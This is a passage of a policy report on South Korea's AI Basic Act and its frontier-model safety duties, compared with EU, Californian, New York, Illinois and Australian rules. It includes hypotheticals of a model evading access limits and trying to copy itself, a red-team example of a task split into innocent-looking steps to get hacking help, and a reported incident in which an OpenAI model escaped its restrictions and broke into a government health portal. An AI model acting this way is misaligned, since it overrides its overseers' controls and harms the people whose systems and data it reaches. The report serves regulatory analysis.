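The ministry's statements are hard to reconcile with these estimates. According to the Asia Business Daily, the ministry said at the September 2025 briefing that no Korean or foreign model had yet reached 10^26 but that it expected some to do so soon. By then, Grok 3 had been available for seven months, and Epoch had already published its finding that the model exceeded the threshold. The ministry may have been counting only figures that developers had confirmed, but its claim was probably wrong about actual training compute.

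Four months later, on the day the law took effect, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported in the Korea Herald the government's broader view that no existing model anywhere met the criteria for the safety duties. This could be true even if several models had passed 10^26, because a model must also meet the technology and risk conditions. Jie does not report which condition the ministry thought the largest models failed. The ministry would struggle to argue that none of them used the most advanced technology, since some model must be the most advanced at any given time. It could more easily argue that no leading general-purpose model posed a broad and serious risk in January 2026, but only by reading the risk condition very strictly.

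### Korean models and foreign developers

South Korea's own leading models are almost certainly below the threshold. The government is paying for chips and training data for a small group of teams building Korean general-purpose models, and narrows the group through a competition every six months until 2027. Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026) lists the models that four teams developed in the first half of 2026: Motif-3 from Motif Technologies, K-EXAONE 2.0 from LG AI Research, A.X K2 from SK Telecom and Solar Open2 250B from Upstage. Epoch included all four in its database of notable models. A model can qualify as notable for its performance or wide use as well as for its size or cost, so inclusion doesn't mean that these models are near 10^26.

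If the "250B" in the name of Upstage's model means 250 billion parameters, and the model uses all of them for every token, Upstage would have needed roughly 67 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, more than four times as many as in the 400-billion-parameter example above. It would have needed even more if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The ministry also praised the teams for competing with fewer resources than the global technology companies.

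The science ministry is funding South Korea's most ambitious models while deciding how to regulate the largest ones. For now, these roles hardly conflict under Article 32, because the developers closest to its requirements are foreign. They could conflict if a Korean team used public money to train a model several times larger than the current ones, because the ministry would have to apply Article 32's test to a project it had chosen and funded.

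For foreign developers, the Decree also settles who needs a local representative to submit safety results. A company with no address or place of business in South Korea must appoint one if it meets any of these tests:

- its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about $680 million);
- its revenue from AI services in the previous year was at least 10 billion won;
- its AI products or services had more than one million daily users in South Korea on average during the last three months of the previous year.

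The consultation draft would have added companies that the ministry had asked for information after an incident. According to Shin & Kim, the final text instead adds companies fined for disobeying a corrective order, which is a narrower condition and is met later. A large AI company would probably meet one of the revenue tests anyway, but a new company with one very large model, little revenue and few Korean users might not.

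### The charge that the test is too narrow

On the day the formal consultation opened, civil-society groups were already calling the regulation "virtually non-existent", Sangeun Lee (2025) reported in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*, an article in the Korean business newspaper Hankyung. Their main examples concerned high-impact AI. The draft added no fields to the Act's list and was unlikely to cover surveillance tools such as the robot dogs at Hyundai Steel's Dangjin plant, which critics said could monitor workers. Hospitals, employers and banks that used AI to make decisions about people would have no duty to explain it. Oh Byung-il, director of the Korean campaign group Digital Justice Network, added that the Act banned nothing, unlike the EU's law.

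The groups' general charge describes the compute test well, though they did not direct these objections at it. The government said that Article 32 applied to no model in the world when it took effect. Jie reports that the government also knew of no domestic service that counted as high-impact AI, though it thought highly autonomous vehicles might qualify later. Two of the Act's three regulated classes were therefore empty or nearly so on the first day, and only the rules on generative AI had much immediate effect.

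The ministry answered in November that it had put promotion ahead of regulation and included only the minimum necessary requirements. It also faced opposing pressure from companies, and industry voices in the Hankyung article warned that regulation would hold back Korean AI. At a briefing two days before the law took effect, Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible for AI policy, called the Act a starting point. He told reporters that "the legislation didn't pass because it's perfect" and that the government had wanted a foundation for further discussion.

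Writing a safety rule before any model falls under it is reasonable. Developers then know the requirements before they train a larger model, and the regulator has time to hire staff and learn how to assess what developers submit. Two forecasts fit this reasoning. The ministry predicted in September that models would soon reach 10^26, and Epoch forecast that the compute threshold alone would cover dozens of models within a few years.

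The defence is weaker for the test as a whole. If Epoch's estimates are right, at least two models had already passed the threshold by January 2026, so the threshold does not explain why Article 32 covered none. Either the ministry had miscounted or it thought the models failed one of the other conditions. A miscount would be easy to correct. If the other conditions were the reason, larger training runs might not bring any models under the article, and whether the law would soon apply to some, as the ministry expected, would depend on how the ministry interpreted two general phrases.

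South Korea's human rights commission also warned that the Decree's lack of clarity would probably create gaps and loopholes, according to Lee's paper for the Stimson Center. The ministry could have clarified the Decree when it proposed further amendments in May 2026, to take effect on 21 July. But the main changes described in Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) concern public purchasing of AI products and people who have difficulty using AI. In August, BSA still described the frontier test as having the same compute threshold and the same two undefined conditions.

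## How developers are to manage risk under the January 2026 guideline

A developer whose AI meets all three conditions must manage the AI's risks and prepare for incidents. The ministry explained how to do this in the draft Notice and draft guideline of September 2025 and in the final guideline of January 2026. The guideline does not bind companies, and Digital Policy Alert notes that the ministry may revise it as the law, the technology or the risks change.

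The draft Notice set minimum duties, according to *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025), a summary by the Korean law firm Bae, Kim & Lee. The draft guideline added detailed methods, examples and forms.

Suppose a company is planning a general-purpose language model with 1.5 trillion parameters, all of them active, and 20 trillion training tokens. The usual formula puts its training compute at 1.8 × 10^26 operations, so the company knows before training starts that the model will exceed the compute threshold.

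### From the plan to the end of training

The company still has to decide whether the model will meet the technology and risk conditions. For the risk condition, the draft guideline listed the system's purpose and field of use, misuse that a developer could reasonably foresee, similar cases in other industries or with existing AI, and the possible extent and severity of harm. BSA objected in October 2025 that the draft did not explain how to carry out the assessment, and that "purpose" was a vague standard for a model with many possible uses. The Seoul company has this problem. It would be safest to assume that the model meets the risk condition, since foreseeable misuse of a leading language model could do serious harm on a large scale.

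Bae, Kim & Lee report that the draft guideline covered when to measure cumulative compute and what to count. If training starts on 1 January and runs at a steady speed for 100 days, cumulative compute passes 10^26 operations on about 25 February. On a strict reading, the company might have no duties in January, when the model has had almost no training.

But the duty to manage risk covers the whole life cycle. Chio, Song and colleagues' *Guidebook to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a guide to European rules by researchers at the Korean AI Safety Institute, describes a life cycle that runs from design and training through deployment and updates to retirement. If the company waited until late February, it would have to reconstruct its reasons for choosing the training data. It might also have spent eight weeks without a plan to protect the partly trained model from theft.

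The Seoul summit commitments were more specific about when to assess risks. Signatories promised to do so before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training", as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The Korean guideline relies more on a fixed schedule. According to Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, developers should document their assessments and update them every quarter. A 100-day training run might include only one such update, even if the model gained new capabilities between updates.

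### Which risks the company must look for

The draft Notice defined risk as the chance that people's use of an AI system would violate fundamental rights or threaten public safety, and counted only technically foreseeable cases. Under the January guideline, according to Eichen, a developer should look for errors, bias, security vulnerabilities, possible misuse and "systemic risks". It should draw on research, past incidents and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model do something harmful.

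Eichen's list does not name weapons or cyberattacks, though both would count as misuse. He mentions loss of control only as an example of a safety incident, alongside major malfunctions. Baker Botts includes "autonomy" among the risks in the September drafts but does not explain what a developer should test. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific, requiring companies that sign its safety chapter to consider four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

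A careful company would test whether its model would help with biological weapons and cyberattacks anyway, because such help would clearly threaten public safety. A less careful one could ask the model a few questions about fraud, concentrate on bias and factual errors, and still have something to report about each kind of risk.

Loss of control fits the draft definition less easily, because that definition concerned the use of an AI system. Suppose that in March, during an internal test, the Seoul company's model gets around the limits on its access to the company's computers. The company could argue that this falls outside the definition because no customer is using the model yet. But internal testing is also a kind of use, and the Act's reference to the whole life cycle supports this broader reading.

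The limit to foreseeable risks is reasonable up to a point, because without it officials could blame a developer for failing to predict something that nobody had predicted. However, large models sometimes have abilities that their developers did not expect, and a company that does little testing will foresee few of them. The quarterly updates partly solve this problem. If another laboratory publishes evidence of a dangerous ability in April, the Seoul company can hardly call that ability unforeseeable in its next assessment.

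The Act does little to resolve these borderline cases. Kim Jong-seong and Hong Jun-ho (2026) point out in *A Legal Analysis of the Concept of Safety under Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that the Act uses "safety" in several provisions without defining it, which leaves the scope of the safety duties unclear.

### How the company assesses and reduces a risk

Suppose the company's red team asks the model for help breaking into a hospital's network. The model refuses direct requests, but when testers split the task into innocent-looking steps, it gives usable help in 30 of 100 attempts.

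The company then has to assess this risk. Eichen lists five factors in the guideline: severity, materiality, likelihood, frequency and manageability. An attack on a hospital could kill patients, so the severity is high. Likelihood depends on how many users would try this and whether they could get the same help elsewhere. Manageability presumably means how well the company could control the problem, for example by detecting and blocking such users.

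The people who assess the risk should come from several disciplines and be independent of the development, business and marketing teams. They can apparently still be employees, since Eichen describes no requirement for an outside auditor. BSA had argued for this kind of arrangement in its comments on the separate rules for high-impact AI, warning that outside auditors could expose trade secrets and personal data and that recognised standards for AI auditors did not yet exist. Both concerns are reasonable, but employees have a conflict of interest, because their employer loses money if they delay a release.

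Next, the company ranks its risks by severity and likelihood and plans how to reduce each one. For the hospital problem, it might train the model to recognise requests split into steps, add a filter that checks whole conversations, or limit some functions to customers whose identity it has verified. The guideline calls for a formal approval process that is stricter for greater risks. For example, a department head might approve the plan for a minor translation error, but the board would have to approve the one for the hospital problem.

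The company then repeats the assessment to check whether the measures worked. If the model now helps in 4 of 100 attempts, for example, the company decides whether that is low enough, since Eichen's account gives no figure or rule. Under a draft guideline for high-impact AI, as summarized by Bae, Kim & Lee, companies were to reduce risks to "an acceptable level", which also doesn't specify how low the risk must be.

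The company also has to choose most of its own tests. Red-teaming is the only method Eichen names, and Baker Botts reports that the draft guideline included good practices for it. In July 2026 the ministry and the Korea Internet & Security Agency published a separate guide to red-teaming for AI security, which defines what to test at four layers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Korea Ministry of Science and ICT and Korea Internet and Security Agency* (2026). Developers could use it to plan their tests, but it is not part of the Article 32 guideline.

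### Preparing for incidents

Before release, the company also needs a system for responding to safety incidents. The Act does not define these, but the guideline defines them as events with a significant impact on life, safety, fundamental rights or public safety. Eichen's examples include harmful or illegal output, leaks of personal data, loss of control and physical harm.

The company must decide what counts as an incident for its own model, then watch for both incidents and early warning signs. If the model tries and fails to copy itself to another computer, this near miss is probably not an incident under the guideline, because nobody has suffered a significant impact. It is still a clear warning sign, so the monitoring system should detect it.

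A dedicated team should manage the response to an incident. Its members need different kinds of expertise, independence from the company's business interests, and access to outside experts when necessary. The company should write procedures for each stage, from recognising an incident to reviewing it afterwards, and train everyone who works on the AI during its life cycle. According to Baker Botts' summary of the September package, operators should also stop or reverse a harmful release if necessary and notify users appropriately. Under the January guideline, the company should also report an incident to the ministry within 24 hours of learning about it, then submit two further reports.

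An independent team may detect a problem but lack the power to withdraw a product that earns most of the company's revenue. Eichen mentions no requirement to give the team that power. The Seoul company would be wise to decide before release who can shut the model down, including outside working hours.

### What the ministry receives

The company must send the ministry documents on its risk management and its incident response system within three months after it determines whether the AI meets the Article 32 test. The draft guideline also covered how to write up the results, what evidence to include and how to submit them.

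The documents may be due before or after a model's release, depending on when the three months start. Suppose the Seoul company plans to release its model on 1 June. If it decides on 25 February, when training passes 10^26 operations, that the model meets the test, its documents are due on 25 May, a week before release. If it waits for its final safety tests and decides on 20 May, the documents are due on 20 August, more than eleven weeks after release. Because the deadline does not depend on the release date, the ministry may learn how the company manages a model's risks only after any harm has begun.

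A company could defend the later date by arguing that it cannot judge the risk condition until it has tested the finished model. That is a fair argument about risk, but the company can predict the compute total long before then. The ministry could avoid the problem by requiring a preliminary filing when training passes the compute threshold and a full filing before release.

The company may have to submit more documents later. Suppose that in September it updates the model to operate other software by itself, and testers find that the model can now carry out parts of a cyberattack. The company has one month to submit them, because the update has increased the risk. The same deadline applies if it discovers a new risk in a model it has not changed.

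The September drafts also required a submission every year, according to Baker Botts and BSA. Eichen's account of the January guideline does not mention one. If the ministry dropped this requirement, a company that made no risky changes and discovered no new risks might never have to file again, though it would still update its assessment every quarter.

Another company can take on these duties by changing the model. Eichen's examples include altering its architecture, fine-tuning it in a way that changes its risks, combining it with high-impact AI, and deploying it in a new setting that expands its use. He also lists "retaining" at least a third of its parameters, which is probably a misprint for "retraining".

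The rules that Eichen and Baker Botts describe do not require any of these documents to be public. The separate rules for high-impact AI do require a company to post on a website the main points of its risk management plan and the contact details of the person responsible. If the Seoul company also sold its model as a hiring tool, it would have to publish a summary of how it managed that tool's risks, but not of how it managed the risk that the underlying model would help someone attack a hospital.

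BSA opposed even the private submissions. In October 2025 it asked the ministry to let companies keep their records and hand them over only if the ministry was investigating actual harm. It argued that frequent filings would take effort away from managing risks, and that sending sensitive documents to the government would create a security risk. The security concern is serious, since a good risk assessment describes a model's weaknesses in detail. But the proposal would defeat much of the purpose of a duty to prevent harm, because the ministry could check a company's precautions only after they had failed. The ministry could not have adopted the proposal in a guideline anyway, since Article 32 requires companies to submit their results.

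### The AI Safety Institute

The Korean AI Safety Institute opened on 27 November 2024 as part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded research body. Article 12 of the AI Basic Act is devoted to the institute. Cooley describes its tasks as evaluating AI risk and developing standards.

The institute tests models but does not permit or stop their release, its director, Kim Myung-joo, explained in ZDNet Korea's *김명주 AI안전연구소장* (2026), an interview published on 19 November. It evaluates risks and provides evidence that companies and the government can use to decide whether to release a model or restrict its dangerous functions.

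So far the institute has assessed the models in the government's programme for Korean general-purpose AI, and has helped assess AI at the technology company Kakao and the National Assembly before they used it. It has also worked with a Singaporean research body on testing AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. The models in the Korean programme are almost certainly below the Article 32 threshold, so most of the institute's experience is with AI that the article doesn't cover.

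The institute's main difficulty with larger models is getting access to them. Kim said that companies do not invite the institute to evaluate their AI just because it wants to, and that it would have to secure access before release through diplomacy and new rules. This is a significant gap in the Korean system, because the developers closest to falling under Article 32 are foreign, and a company can complete every step in Eichen's account without giving the institute access to its model.

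The Seoul company could still ask the institute for help. Kim wants the government to build a test facility, cut off from outside networks, that Korean companies could share. The institute could use it to observe whether a model finds a weakness in a computer system, gets in and reaches its target, instead of only asking the model separate questions about security. Such tests take longer and need more computing power. Kim said the institute could not do every kind of assessment itself, and he wants specialist companies to do some of them, because testing whether AI helps people make dangerous chemicals requires different skills from testing whether it is addictive for teenagers.

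The public might not see the institute's test results. *AI Safety Research Director*, Asia Business Daily's January 2025 interview with Kim, reported that the institute would not disclose them. The interview also reported a plan to develop an AI risk management system with LG, Naver, Kakao and others. This would most help Korean developers that have not yet built their own system.

### Would an existing safety framework be enough?

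Many large developers have already written safety frameworks. Those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and stricter deployment controls, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains. For example, a company might decide in advance that a model able to give substantial help with a biological weapon needs better protection against theft and closer monitoring of its users.

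Developers have also made commitments under the EU's code of practice. Chio and colleagues list Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon among its signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. No major Korean developer is on the list. Signing is voluntary, but a signatory can use the code to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act, while other developers may have to provide more evidence of compliance.

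Much like the Korean guideline, the code's safety chapter requires a documented system for identifying, assessing and reducing risks throughout a model's life cycle, but its requirements differ from the Korean ones in several ways. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) describes the code's requirements in more detail.

| Point | Korean guideline, as Eichen describes it | EU code's safety and security chapter |
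|---|---|---|
| Risks | Systemic risks, errors, bias, security vulnerabilities and misuse | Systemic risks |
| How much risk may remain | No stated limit; greater risks need more demanding approval | The developer sets tiers of acceptable risk in its framework |
| Updates | New assessment every quarter | Framework kept up to date with the state of the art |
| Documents for the regulator | Due three months after the developer determines whether the AI meets the test | Framework confirmed at least two weeks before release; regulator gets access within five business days of confirmation |

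The ministry seems to have wanted companies to reuse their existing work. According to Bae, Kim & Lee, the draft guideline referred to EU and American standards to make it easier to comply with several sets of rules. Baker Botts reports that the drafts matched their requirements to the EU's AI Act, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, and Korean industry standards.

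A developer with a strong framework would therefore already have much of the material. It would have to add a quarterly assessment by independent staff and cover everyday problems, such as bias and leaks of personal data, that a framework for catastrophic risks might leave out. It should also repeat some tests in Korean, because a model can be less safe in one language than in another, as Kim pointed out in the ZDNet interview. Eichen advises companies not to assume their existing compliance programmes will be enough.

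Smaller or less cautious developers may have much less in place. Of the twenty companies that eventually signed the Seoul commitments, eight had not published the safety framework they promised, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The Korean guideline would be more useful to such companies than to Anthropic or OpenAI, because it gives them a sequence of steps to follow and records to keep.

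However, the company frameworks can be stricter than the guideline about releasing a model whose risks remain intolerable. Companies promised in Seoul to withhold such a model, and Eichen describes no similar requirement in the guideline. If the Seoul company's model still gave usable help with 4 of 100 attempted attacks on a hospital, the company could apparently release it under the guideline after recording the risk, getting approval at the required level and repeating the assessment.

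## The law takes effect in January 2026, and whether it was the first

"The AI Basic Act comes into full effect today," President Lee Jae Myung said on 22 January 2026, according to LexisNexis' *South Korean law to regulate AI takes effect*. The same day, Jie reported in the Korea Herald that other officials described the legal safety duties for frontier AI as a world-first legislative step.

Deputy minister Kim Kyeong-man had been more modest at his briefing two days earlier. "This is not about boasting that we are the first in the world," he told reporters, and said the ministry was working from "the most basic level of global consensus". A rule based on global consensus is unlikely to be the first of its kind, unless Kim meant a consensus on voluntary promises, such as those companies made in Seoul in 2024.

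The government also claimed, more broadly, that the Act was the world's first comprehensive set of AI laws. Being first was part of its strategy. In *Why South Korea is vying to be first to regulate AI*, Jie (2026) described a bid to shape global rules that had left many Korean companies unsure what the law required of them.

### How the press repeated the claim

Some journalists reported the claim to be first without endorsing it. Shim, reporting for Reuters, wrote that South Korea had introduced "what it says is" the first comprehensive set of AI laws. Mok (2026), in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, also attributed the claim to the government.

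Other outlets stated the claim as fact. KPL, the Lao state news agency, carried a story from the South Korean agency Yonhap, *Republic of Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law* (2026), that called South Korea the first country to enact a comprehensive AI law. Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation* repeated the narrower claim about frontier AI. CoinGeek (2026) credited the EU with the first AI law but called South Korea the first jurisdiction with safety requirements for frontier systems.

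CoinGeek's version leaves out the frontier safety rules in the EU's AI Act. Jie's article may explain the mistake. It contrasts an EU approach based on how people use AI, in fields such as health care and recruitment, with a Korean approach based on technical thresholds. That describes only part of the EU's Act, which also has a chapter on general-purpose models with its own compute threshold.

### Which law came first

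| Law | Adopted | Frontier duties apply from | Fines possible from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| AI Basic Act | 26 December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | Generally not before January 2027 |

The EU's duties for frontier models had applied for almost six months when the Korean Act took effect. Lee Na-yeon and Nam Hyeok-woo's ZDNet Korea report *EU AI법 집행 본격화* (2026) gives August 2025 as the start date for the EU's rules on general-purpose models, and 2 August 2026 for the European Commission's powers to investigate and fine their developers. Models already on the European market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but a new model released that October had to comply from the day of its release.

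The Korean claim is true if limited to national laws. The EU is not a country, California is a state, and no other national legislature seems to have passed safety requirements specifically for AI trained with the most computing power. In the Stimson Center paper, Lee similarly limits the broader claim, calling the Act the first "national" comprehensive framework and noting that the EU's came earlier.

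South Korea was the second jurisdiction to adopt such duties, after the EU and nine months before California. It was the third where they began to apply, three weeks after California. It was also not the first country where they applied, because an EU regulation is directly binding in every member state. A company releasing a very large model in France or Germany already had to assess and reduce the model's risks in 2025.

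The United States had also imposed a national duty on frontier developers earlier, through an executive order by President Biden. The order was not a statute, and it required developers to submit reports but not to reduce risks. It is therefore consistent with the narrow claim about the Korean law, but it means South Korea was not the first country to place legal duties of any kind on these developers.

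California would be first if a law counted only once penalties were available, because its attorney general could seek them from 1 January 2026. A defender of the claim that South Korea was first could use this standard to discount the EU's duties, which applied before the Commission could impose fines. But it would also count against South Korea, whose ministry had promised a grace period of at least a year and believed that no existing model met the Article 32 test.

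A better argument for discounting California is that SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it, but they largely decide how demanding the plan is, whereas Article 32 directly requires companies to reduce risks. The EU's AI Act also does this, however, so South Korea would still be second even without California.

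The broader claim, about comprehensive AI laws, is easier to defend if "first" refers to a law in full effect. Park calls the Korean Act the "first fully implemented horizontal AI regulatory regime", where "horizontal" means covering all sectors. The EU is introducing its law in stages and has postponed much of it. Lee and Nam report that the rules for high-risk systems used in areas such as hiring and credit scoring will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2028. Italy's own AI law took effect before Korea's, in October 2025, but it largely supplements the EU's, so the claim depends on what counts as comprehensive.

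The EU law's chapter on general-purpose models was among its first parts to apply, so the EU's delays do not support the claim that South Korea was first on frontier AI. Calling the Korean law fully implemented also overstates the status of Article 32, because the ministry had not yet issued the Notice. AJP, a Korean news agency, called South Korea the first country to "enforce" a comprehensive AI law, but the government was promising that same day not to fine anyone for at least a year.

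### Different thresholds in South Korea and the EU

South Korea's compute threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's 10^25. California uses the same number as South Korea, but a model must exceed it to meet California's threshold, while reaching it is enough to meet South Korea's.

The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example falls between the two thresholds, at about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so its developer would have extra safety duties in Europe but none under Article 32.

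The laws also use their thresholds differently. In the EU, the developer of a model above the threshold can argue to the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach are comparable. In South Korea, no model below the threshold can qualify as high-performance AI, however dangerous it is. California defines a frontier model by compute alone, but most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

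Suppose a Korean start-up with little revenue uses unusually efficient methods to train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, and the model is excellent at breaking into computer networks. The EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk if the start-up sold it in Europe. Neither California's law nor Article 32 would apply. If the start-up used 2 × 10^26 operations instead, California would impose only its lighter duties because the company has so little revenue. Article 32 would impose its full duties if the model also met the other two conditions, because the Korean test doesn't consider revenue.

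The EU also requires developers to contact the regulator earlier. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The Seoul company in the earlier example would pass the EU threshold on 6 January, about seven weeks before the Korean one. Because it knows its total training compute in advance, it would have to notify the Commission around the time training starts if it planned to release the model in Europe. In South Korea, its first documents might not be due until late May or August.

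### What developers must do under each law

| | South Korea, Article 32 | EU, models with systemic risk | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of AI that reaches 10^26 operations and meets the technology and risk conditions | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
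| What they must assess | Risks throughout the AI's life cycle | Systemic risks to the EU | Catastrophic risks |
| What they must publish | No safety documents | A summary of training content; in some cases, summaries of safety documents under the code of practice | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model |
| Who receives reports | The science ministry | The Commission's AI Office; national authorities too for serious incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
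| Largest fine | 30 million won (about $20,000) | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

South Korea's law covers the fewest models but potentially the most kinds of harm. California counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve particular dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model escaping its developer's control. Leaking thousands of people's medical records would not meet that definition. Under the Korean guideline, developers should consider leaks, bias and factual errors as well as catastrophes.

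When a law covers more kinds of harm, a company with limited staff could spend most of its effort on frequent, minor problems that are easy to measure, and little on rare dangers that could kill many people. California's definition keeps attention on the worst cases but leaves ordinary harms to other laws.

The EU is stricter than South Korea about how developers assess risk. According to the copy of the EU's AI Act kept by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project, developers must evaluate their models using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and carry out adversarial testing, or red-teaming. The Act also explicitly requires them to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Article 32 of South Korea's Act does not prescribe any tests or mention the security of the model itself.

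This difference may be typical of countries outside the EU. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied places that, like South Korea, have influence over AI but host no frontier developer. They found that only the EU placed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, and that just 22 percent of the provisions they examined were in binding law. They treat risk assessment and evaluation as separate categories, so a law like Article 32 can require the first without the second. By their measure, a binding duty to assess and reduce frontier risks is still fairly unusual, even if South Korea was not the first to adopt one.

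The Korean law requires less publication than California's or the EU's rules. In California, anyone can read a large developer's safety framework and compare it with what the company does, although companies can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety. The EU's rules are less open than California's, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code should publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when this is needed to reduce risks. In South Korea, companies submit the documents to the ministry, and outsiders have to trust it to notice what is missing.

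Keeping the documents private lets a company describe a weakness to the regulator more frankly than it could in public, where attackers would read about it too. But the regulator needs the staff and expertise to question what it receives. The ministry says no model has yet qualified, so it has no experience reviewing these documents. Article 32 also lacks California's protection for employees who report dangers inside their companies, which ZDNet Korea noted in a November 2026 comparison of frontier laws.

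### How far apart the fines are

A single $1 million penalty in California would be about 49 times the largest Korean fine. For a company with $10 billion in annual turnover, the EU's maximum would be $300 million, nearly 15,000 times the Korean maximum. South Korea can impose its fine only after a company ignores an order to correct a violation.

For a company with revenue of 1 trillion won, the maximum Korean fine would be 0.003 percent of revenue, compared with up to 3 percent in the EU.

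Maximum fines are only a rough guide to enforcement. The Commission may never impose a fine near its maximum, and a large company might comply with Korean law to protect its reputation or its relationship with the government. But a company that can afford to train a model past 10^26 operations can easily afford 30 million won, so the Korean fine would deter it mainly through publicity.

### New York, Illinois and Australia

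Other governments have followed with their own frontier AI laws. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025, a month before the Korean law took effect, and signed a revised version in March 2026. The act applies from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Hochul thought the original bill was not specific enough and that the amendments aligned it with California's law. The law firm Davis Polk describes two levels of duties, the heavier of which applies to large developers and requires them to publish and follow a safety framework.

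New York opened the registration portal for its RAISE Act on 10 November 2026. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must register by 1 January and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A week after the portal opened, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

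Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that also takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require an annual audit by an independent third party. The audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that it was dropped during negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

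An Illinois auditor will check whether a company follows its own safety framework. This could expose a company that promises tests and doesn't run them, but a company with a weak framework could still pass. South Korea's guideline has no comparable outside check.

Australia announced its plans on the same day New York opened its portal. The government wants to impose six safety and security duties on frontier AI companies, which it defines as the developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly report incidents to the government. A new regulator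 would enforce these duties with significant penalties. The government has not set a date for introducing the bill.

The Australian plan followed an incident in June 2026, when an OpenAI model got around its restrictions during training and broke into a government health statistics portal, including a section with private files. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general email inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules.

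Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called Australia "a first mover in this space". His claim is weaker than the Korean one, because Australia had only a plan, while South Korea, the EU and California already had laws in force. Australia could still be early in giving outsiders a legal right to test the models themselves, which would go beyond the Illinois audits. Such a right would also address the Korean AI Safety Institute's main difficulty, getting access to foreign models before release.

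South Korea hoped to shape global rules, but it has had little visible influence on frontier safety laws elsewhere so far. New York aligned its law with California's, and Latham & Watkins describe the Illinois law as modelled substantially on both. Where developers are based may have mattered more than which law came first. Several of the largest are in California, so other American states that copied its law could expect those companies to have the necessary documents already. These states had less reason to copy a Korean law that, according to the South Korean government, did not yet apply to any model.

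## The draft rules of August 2026 on modified models and incident reports

In August 2026, the science ministry consulted on a new draft of the Notice on Methods for Implementing the AI Safety Assurance Obligation, which Article 32 calls for. If the ministry adopts the draft, incident reports that the January guideline only recommends will become compulsory, and a company that modifies someone else's model may take on all of a developer's duties.

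The response BSA filed on 24 August quotes the draft's main rules on scope, definitions and incident reports, and the Korean version gives some of them more fully. BSA represents companies that the Notice could bind, and its response concentrates on the passages they dislike.

The draft was probably not final by mid-November. ZDNet Korea's 14 November explanation of Article 32 described the duties in the Act and the three conditions in the Decree but mentioned no Notice. BSA had asked the ministry to wait until it finished reviewing the whole Act.

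### Which computation counts

Under Article 3(2) of the draft, cumulative compute includes "any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning", in BSA's translation. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually to adapt a finished model to a particular task.

Pre-processing can matter because developers now use one model to prepare the text that trains another. At about two operations per parameter per token, a model with 10 billion parameters that processes 20 trillion tokens to filter out poor text performs 4 × 10^23 operations, or 0.4% of the threshold. A model with a trillion parameters that generates 5 trillion tokens of training text performs about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. Generating text may not be "pre-processing", but it is surely related to training.

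The draft lets developers leave out computation that "made no substantial contribution to the actual improvement of the AI's capabilities". A failed training run that produced nothing useful is an obvious example, but safety training is less clear. Teaching a model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks makes it safer without making it more capable, so a developer could argue for excluding that training. Excluding it would be sensible, because developers might otherwise do less safety training to avoid pushing a model over the threshold.

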